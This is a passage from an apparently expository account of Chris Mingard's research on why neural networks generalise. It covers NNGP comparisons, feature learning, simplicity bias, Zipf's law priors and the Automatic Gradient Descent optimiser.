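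The trained networks and the NNGP did about equally well on average. Mingard gives figures of 85.3% and 83.9% and calls them errors, but they are almost certainly accuracies, since guessing would be right half the time. The two methods often failed on different images. The NNGP misclassified two of the test images about 75% of the time, while the trained networks misclassified them about 5% of the time. The probabilities of whole functions also matched less closely than on MNIST. Mingard concluded that the prior P(f) "is not sufficient to understand generalisation".

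He attributed the mismatch to feature learning. To support this, he compared the hidden features before and after training. They had changed a good deal in this network but very little in the wide MNIST network from his 2021 paper. The experiment does not show whether the mismatch arises because SGD differs from random sampling or because random sampling in a finite network differs from the infinitely wide NNGP. Distinguishing between these would require the finite-width comparison that Mingard had asked for in the forum discussion.

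Mingard also tested the chaotic tanh networks he had mentioned in his blog post. He trained five-layer networks on MNIST with Adam and compared them with draws from the NNGP posterior. When the initial weights were small, the mean errors were 0.29% for the networks and 0.23% for the NNGP. When he made the weights five times larger, the networks' error was 9.81% and the NNGP's was 41.0%.

With large initial weights, each draw from the posterior is very noisy, but a majority vote over many draws removes most of the noise and has an error of about 10%. The trained networks behaved like the majority vote, so feature learning was not the cause this time. An optimiser can therefore generalise much better than a typical posterior sample without learning anything that the NNGP lacks.

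### When learned features help

Mingard had been studying features since 2022, when he and Soufiane Hayou worked with lead author Y. Lou on a paper about where features form in deep networks. Information about the input fades as it passes forward through the layers, and information about the error fades as it passes back. Their theory predicts that the layer best aligned with the target is where these two effects balance, at a depth proportional to L^(3/5) in a network of L layers.

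In their 2024 paper, Nam and colleagues measured how close a network's last hidden layer comes to representing only the features that its outputs need. Nam conceived the project and ran the vast majority of the experiments, while he and Mingard shared the theory. Their measure is

D_LR = 1 − CKA(T, T_MP)

T describes which patterns the last hidden layer represents and how strongly. T_MP describes an ideal layer that represents only the patterns in the network's outputs, with equal strength. CKA is a standard similarity score between 0 and 1. On the overall measure, a network that has learned only the features it needs scores close to 0, and one that relies on many random features scores higher. The measure does not use the correct labels, so it can be low even when the network generalises badly.

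| Task and network | Condition | Test accuracy | D_LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | All layers trained | 99.1% | 0.043 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | Only last layer trained | 96.8% | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Correct labels | 95.0% | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | All labels shuffled | 9.5% | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | No batch normalisation | 21.7% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | Batch normalisation | 72.0% | 0.073 |

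ResNet18 scored almost the same with shuffled labels as with correct ones, though its accuracy on new images fell to the level of guessing. Nam and colleagues also built a case where feature learning did harm. They wrote the correct label into the first ten pixels of each MNIST training image and a random label into the same pixels of each test image. A network with all its layers trained relied on those pixels and did badly on the test images, while one with only its last layer trained used the whole image and did better. The example is artificial, but it shows that learned features are useful only if the patterns in the training data also hold in new data.

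Other experiments from this project relate directly to Mingard's 2021 conjecture. Nam, with input from Mingard, varied the width of the last hidden layer in a five-layer convolutional network on MNIST. With the earlier layers frozen, the network needed about 1,000 units to fit all the training images, while full training needed only 20. Mingard had predicted this reduction in width. But at a width of 1,000, the frozen network reached only 95% accuracy on the test images, while the fully trained one came close to 100%. In his thesis, Mingard accepts that feature learning clearly helped generalisation here, even though the frozen network had enough features to fit the data.

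The advantage also grew with the amount of data. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, ResNet18's error fell about as quickly as the matching NNGP's. Somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 training images, the network's features became much more concentrated and its error began to fall faster, while the NNGP's error kept falling at the slower rate. Mingard left open whether the change in features caused the improvement, but the pattern is close to what interstice had expected on harder problems.

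Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, separated the amount of feature learning from its usefulness. They defined usefulness as

Δ(m) = error of the NTK − error of the network,

where both learn from the same m examples. The NTK, the model of infinitely wide training that Mingard had tested in 2021, keeps its features fixed. Göring and colleagues compared the two on "staircase" functions, in which each term builds on earlier ones, as in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Beyond about 1,000 examples, the networks' error was smaller by orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, the two stayed close until about 10,000 examples.

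In the staircase result, the network and the NTK predictor both fit every training example exactly, but the NTK predictor learns a worse function. This difference in inductive bias is hard to reconcile with the idea that features only help a network express its target.

Göring and colleagues then tested whether existing measures of feature learning could detect useful features. They trained networks on correct and shuffled labels, reasoning that a measure of usefulness should distinguish the two groups. On CIFAR-10, neither of the two measures they tried distinguished them. On staircase functions, a measure based on change in the NTK seemed to work at first, separating the groups at about 3,000 examples. But when the researchers rescaled the networks' outputs, the separation disappeared while the error hardly changed. Mingard had been right to doubt that feature learning guarantees better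 generalisation, but learned features make a very large difference on some tasks.

### Random sampling with learned features

In their mean-field paper, also from 2025, Göring and colleagues studied finite networks that do sample from a Bayesian posterior. They trained two-layer networks with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent on the whole training set with added random noise and a steady pull of the weights towards zero. With very small steps and enough time, SGLD reaches parameters θ with probability

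p(θ|S) ∝ p(θ) exp[−Σ(f_θ(x) − y)² / (2κ²m)]

Here p(θ) is the prior over parameters, the sum runs over the m training examples, and κ controls how much error the posterior allows. This is a softer version of keeping only the random networks that fit the data.

The main task was sparse parity, in which each input was 35 numbers, each −1 or 1, and the correct output was the product of four of them. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* also uses parity as its example of a simple function, but methods with fixed features need a very large number of examples to learn it. With 100 training examples, the 512 hidden units showed almost no connection to the target. Beyond a critical number of examples, somewhere below 1,000, a few units abruptly aligned with the target and test error fell quickly. The NNGP improved only gradually with more examples. In one trained network, nine units did nearly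 all the computation, with large weights on the four relevant inputs.

A simple mean-field model, which replaces the other units' influence on each unit with an average, predicted roughly when the change would begin but not how much the network would then improve. The model left out competition between units. Units that happen to align slightly better with the target receive larger updates. As they reduce the error, less of it remains for the other units to learn from, and the pull towards zero shrinks those units' weights. When Göring and colleagues let the model adjust the typical weight size for each input separately, it closely matched the networks' error.

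Both sides of the 2021 argument were partly wrong. Random sampling can produce specialised units in a finite network, as Mingard had expected, whereas interstice had thought it strange that finite width would help. But those units also make the network generalise far better than the NNGP, which Mingard's account of feature learning did not predict. Göring had the original idea for both 2025 papers and did most of the theory and experiments. Mingard describes himself as a secondary contributor who helped interpret the results.

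The mean-field results cover two-layer networks and targets that depend on a few inputs or a simple combination of them. They also describe SGLD after it has settled into its final distribution, while Mingard's earlier experiments mostly stopped SGD as soon as it fitted the data. Mingard says in his thesis that his experiments gave no way to determine how accurately a Bayesian posterior describes networks that learn features under ordinary training.

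## Doctoral work from 2023 to 2026: Occam's razor, Zipf's law and a new optimiser

Mingard built his thesis around the questions of why overparameterised networks generalise and why an optimiser's settings affect generalisation. He answers the first mainly with the prior. The second led him to feature learning and then to designing an optimiser. His best-known paper from the doctorate deals with the first question.

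### Turning the bias down

By 2023 there was good evidence that neural networks have a simplicity bias and that they generalise. It was harder to show that the bias causes the generalisation, because nobody had a way to change the bias much, and some other property of the networks might have been responsible. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Henry Rees and colleagues found a way to weaken the bias. They posted a preprint in April 2023, and *Nature Communications* published the paper in January 2025. Mingard and Rees, a master's student, were joint first authors.

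The method relies on tanh units, which convert their total input to a value between −1 and 1. The group varied σ_w, the standard deviation of the random initial weights. When σ_w is small, the network is in the ordered regime, where similar inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers and usually get the same label. When σ_w is large, the network is in the chaotic regime that Mingard had mentioned in his blog post. Most units then have outputs near −1 or 1, a small change in the input can flip some of them, and a random network computes something close to a random function. Changing σ_w has little effect on ReLU networks, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number rescales the output without changing its sign (if there are no added constants).

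The main test network had seven binary inputs and ten layers, with 40 units in each hidden layer. The group drew 100 million sets of parameters for each of several values of σ_w between 1 and 8. The prior closely resembled that of a ReLU network at σ_w = 1, but probability fell more slowly with complexity at higher values.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, networks with σ_w = 8 made far more errors than those with σ_w = 1. The σ_w = 1 networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks usually learned a more complex one. The gap in errors narrowed for more complex targets, and both did badly on very complex ones.

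### Why the bias must be exponential

The σ_w = 8 networks were still strongly biased towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average function has a probability of 2^−128, so each of the simplest functions would still appear only about three times in 100 trillion draws.

Complex functions far outnumber simple ones. Half of all strings of a given length can be compressed by at most one bit, and the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. P(K), the total probability of all functions with complexity K, therefore depends on whether the bias towards simple functions offsets this growth. Suppose each function's probability falls as 2^−aK, with a equal to 0.8. A function 100 bits more complex than another is then 2^80 times less probable, but there are 2^100 times as many functions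 at the higher complexity, so as a group they are about a million times more probable. When a is 1, the two effects cancel. If probability fell more slowly than exponentially, for example as 1/K², it would barely offset the growth in number.

In the group's samples, P(K) was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and heavily concentrated on complex functions at σ_w = 8. The preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, described the bias as "strong enough to counteract" the growth in the number of functions, while the journal version says the bias "exactly counteracts" that growth. The earlier wording fits the evidence better, since the group measured complexity with a Lempel-Ziv approximation and could observe only functions common enough to appear in 100 million draws.

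In another experiment, the group connected this to the classical idea of capacity by setting a limit on complexity and discarding every trained network that exceeded it. They did the same for a learner that picks at random among all the functions that fit the training data. The random learner did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and its error grew steadily as the limit rose, as classical theory predicts. For networks with σ_w = 1, raising the limit further made little difference because they rarely learned the more complex functions it allowed. In 10,000 runs on one target, none of these networks learned a function with a Lempel-Ziv complexity much above 70, while none of the σ_w = 8 networks learned one much below it.

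### Predicting what SGD finds

If the prior matters as much as Mingard believed, it should help predict the outcome of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, that is about 8% for a function wrong on 5 of the 128 inputs, and about one in 100 million for a function wrong on 32 of them. The group combined this with the prior:

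P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

For ε(K) they used the five most accurate functions they had found at each level of complexity, because accurate functions dominate the total. Using one function or 50 instead made little difference.

The first factor depends only on the network and the second only on the data. Their product closely followed the complexities of the functions that SGD learned for three targets, with training sets of 32, 64 and 100 examples and both values of σ_w. This is the paper's strongest evidence, because the same formula accounts for both the networks that generalise and those that don't. The formula predicts how complex the learned function will be, but not which function of that complexity SGD will find.

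### Tests on images

The group trained fully connected tanh networks with 200 units per hidden layer on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used SGD with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.001, and stopped once a network classified every training image correctly. Test error rose as they increased σ_w from 1 to 2.5. It also tended to rise with depth, which pushes a network further into the chaotic regime.

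They measured complexity by the share of images close to a point where the label changes. Among 20,000 random ten-layer networks at each setting, complex labellings of MNIST were much more common at σ_w = 2 than at σ_w = 1. They then made the target more complex by randomising 25% or 50% of the training labels. As in the Boolean experiments, the networks more strongly biased towards simplicity lost some of their advantage.

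These results agree with the theory but are a less direct test of it, because the networks were too large for the group to calculate the likelihoods and σ_w changes the starting point of training as well as the prior. In Mingard's later comparison on MNIST, trained chaotic networks made far fewer errors than typical samples from the posterior, so estimates based on the prior alone can greatly overstate how much large initial weights harm generalisation.

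### Where simplicity is not enough

When the paper appeared, Mingard said that researchers would have to look beyond simplicity to explain why some good architectures outperform others. Louis made the same point in a commentary for the University of Oxford. His example was convolutional networks, which do well on images partly because they treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. This property is separate from a general bias towards simple functions.

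A preference for simplicity can also do harm, and in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues looked for practical tasks where it does. They replaced the ReLU with a flexible curve and adjusted its shape to improve accuracy on held-out data, retraining the network from a new random start each time. Damien Teney is presumably the D. Teney who later examined Mingard's thesis.

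On image classification, this gained almost nothing, and when the search started from a ReLU it produced a smooth variant that many researchers already use. Other tasks gave different results:

- On 16 datasets of the kind people keep in spreadsheets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees. The learned curves closed the gap by allowing sharper jumps in the output.
- When the group asked a network to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the learned curves improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.
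- On addition modulo 27, the learned curves made training about ten times faster and removed "grokking", a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising.
- When each image combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 picture and either could predict the label, ReLU networks used only the digit. A different curve made them rely more on the picture.

Teney and colleagues agree with Mingard that the bias comes mainly from the architecture and not from SGD. Their findings are also compatible with the Occam's razor paper, which predicts poor results on complex targets. But the findings weaken the assumption that real data are generally simple in the way networks are biased towards. The experiments used small networks, so it is unclear how much this mismatch affects larger modern architectures.

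In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues developed the idea in another direction. They treated a network as if it were choosing the model with the lowest total cost:

cost = bits to describe the model + N × average bits to encode each label using the model,

where N is the number of training examples. With little data, a crude but simple model is cheapest. With more data, its mistakes add up and a more complex model becomes worthwhile. The posterior in Mingard's paper has the same form: if P(f) is proportional to 2^−K(f), taking logarithms gives a fixed cost of K(f) bits plus a cost for every example.

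Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured MNIST digits. The networks had to tell low digits from high ones, and colour was an easy but unreliable clue. They relied on colour when they had few examples and switched to shape when they had more. In another version, the images carried watermarks that predicted the label well but took many examples to memorise. The networks used shape first and the watermarks only once they had enough data. The predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the variations.

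This is good evidence that complexity and the amount of data together determine what a network learns. Marty and colleagues did not test whether the prior cancels the growth in the number of functions, because they measured complexity by how much data a network needs to learn a feature and did not measure a prior.

### A network that is also a logical formula

For his thesis, Mingard designed a small network in which a function's complexity is exactly related to the weights, a relation that is not obvious with Lempel-Ziv complexity. A formula in disjunctive normal form is a list of clauses joined by OR, and each clause joins inputs or their negations by AND, as in "(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR x₃". In his network, each hidden unit is one clause. A first-layer weight of 1 means the clause includes that input, −1 means it includes the input's negation, and 0 means it ignores the input, so the example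 formula needs three non-zero weights. A function's complexity is the length of its shortest formula, which equals the smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights that can produce the function.

Since every weight is −1, 0 or 1, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, counts the non-zero ones. It multiplies the posterior probability of a function by roughly e^(−λK), where K is the function's formula length and λ is the strength of the penalty. Mingard tested this on parity, where the output is 1 if an odd number of the chosen inputs are 1. For the parity of four inputs out of seven, the run he illustrates reached 89% test accuracy without weight decay. With it, the network reached 100%, and its first layer contained exactly the shortest formula, which has eight clauses.

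Weight decay no longer helped on the parity of five or more inputs. On the parity of all seven, more training data lowered test accuracy. Flipping any one input flips the answer, so a test input's nearest neighbours all have the opposite label, which helps explain the drop. Parity functions were also much rarer under the prior than other functions with formulas of similar length, which illustrates interstice's point that simple functions can have small volumes.

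The model also shows a limit of the prior, because weight decay moved the network towards solutions that are rare among random parameters and made it generalise better. Mingard trained these networks mainly by random sampling, since ordinary SGD needs weights that can change smoothly.

### Zipf's law and the limits of learning

If a function's probability is about 2^−K and about 2^K functions are at least as simple, then its probability is inversely proportional to its rank. This is Zipf's law, which Valle-Pérez and colleagues had seen in 2018. Mingard found it in a wide variety of systems, including convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a transformer and a graph neural network. For each system, he drew 100 million random networks and recorded how they sorted 20 or 100 inputs into two classes. With 20 inputs there are about a million possible labellings, and the law held over almost the whole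 range.

*Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2014) showed how a few hidden variables that influence many observations at once can produce this pattern. Mingard and his co-authors argue that a random network's outputs behave similarly because they are strongly correlated with one another.

The thesis goes on to argue that efficient learning requires such a prior. Suppose P(f) is proportional to 1/rank^α. With 100 inputs there are 2^100 labellings. When α is 1, the top 2^50 share about half the total probability. When α is 0.5, they share only about 3 parts in 100 million, so nearly all the probability lies with functions far down the list. Even if the ranking is ideal, with functions closest to the target first, the test error ε of a learner that fits a fraction q of the inputs cannot fall below the solution of

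ln(1/ε − 1) = α ln(1/((1 − q)ε) − 1).

For α = 0.5 and half the inputs, this gives an error of about 29%, however many inputs there are. At α = 1 the minimum falls to zero. If α is above 1, a learner that tolerates some training errors will underfit many possible targets because the prior is so concentrated.

In tests on chaotic networks, increasing σ_w pushed α below 1 and reduced accuracy on MNIST, as the theory predicts. But Zipf's law does not guarantee good learning, because a prior that ignores the content of the inputs can also follow it, and different architectures rank the functions differently. The proof applies to Bayesian learners and does not directly cover SGD.

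Sean Ridout, who was mainly responsible for the lower bounds, presented the argument at an American Physical Society meeting in 2024. The presentation, *Bounds on learning with power-law priors*, was by Ridout, Nemenman and colleagues. In his thesis, Mingard describes the full paper as unpublished and due for submission in late 2025. It does not appear to have been published since.

### Automatic Gradient Descent

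Most optimisers need someone to choose a learning rate, often by trial and error. In 2023 Jeremy Bernstein, Mingard and three colleagues proposed Automatic Gradient Descent (AGD), which calculates the learning rate from the network and the gradient. Bernstein had the idea and did most of the derivations with Mingard's help, while Mingard ran the experiments.

The derivation uses a standard technique called majorise-minimise. At each step one finds an upper limit on the loss (the measure of training error) that touches it at the current weights, and then moves to the lowest point of that limit. In a network with D layers, suppose each layer's weights change by a fraction η/D of their size. The changes compound from layer to layer, but the output changes by at most a factor of (1 + η/D)^D − 1, which is no more than e^η − 1. For squared error, this leads to

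new loss ≤ old loss − ηG + ½(e^η − 1)².

Here G summarises the size of the gradient. If layer k has d_(k−1) inputs and d_k outputs, and g_k is its gradient, then G is the average over all layers of √(d_k/d_(k−1)) × ‖g_k‖. The term ηG is the improvement that the gradient promises, and the last term allows for the network's response not being a straight line. The limit is lowest when e^η(e^η − 1) = G, which gives

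η = ln[(1 + √(1 + 4G)) / 2].

Each layer then moves against its gradient by (η/D) × √(d_k/d_(k−1)). If G is 0.75, η is about 0.41. When G is very small, η almost equals G, so the steps shrink automatically as the gradient does. The derivation assumes that the network is fully connected, with ReLU activations and suitably scaled weights, that a single direction dominates each layer's gradient, and that one of the error terms cancels out. The group adapted the method to convolutional networks without a full proof.

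AGD trained a 32-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 that SGD and Adam could not train at their default learning rates. Adam with a tuned learning rate slightly outperformed AGD on other networks.

| Network and data | AGD test accuracy | Tuned Adam test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16-layer fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | 52.7% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 67.4% | 69.7% |

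On ImageNet, AGD trained a ResNet-50 to 65.5% accuracy in 350 passes through the data. This beat an untuned baseline of SGD with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, but SGD with the usual refinements did better than AGD.

AGD also leaves some choices to the user, including batch size. On a four-layer network, its test accuracy ranged from 55.0% with batches of 32 to 60.0% with batches of 1,024. In later work, Large and colleagues stopped trying to remove every setting and looked for ones that keep working as a network grows. They brought back weight decay and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Mingard reports that their method trained faster and generalised markedly better than AGD.
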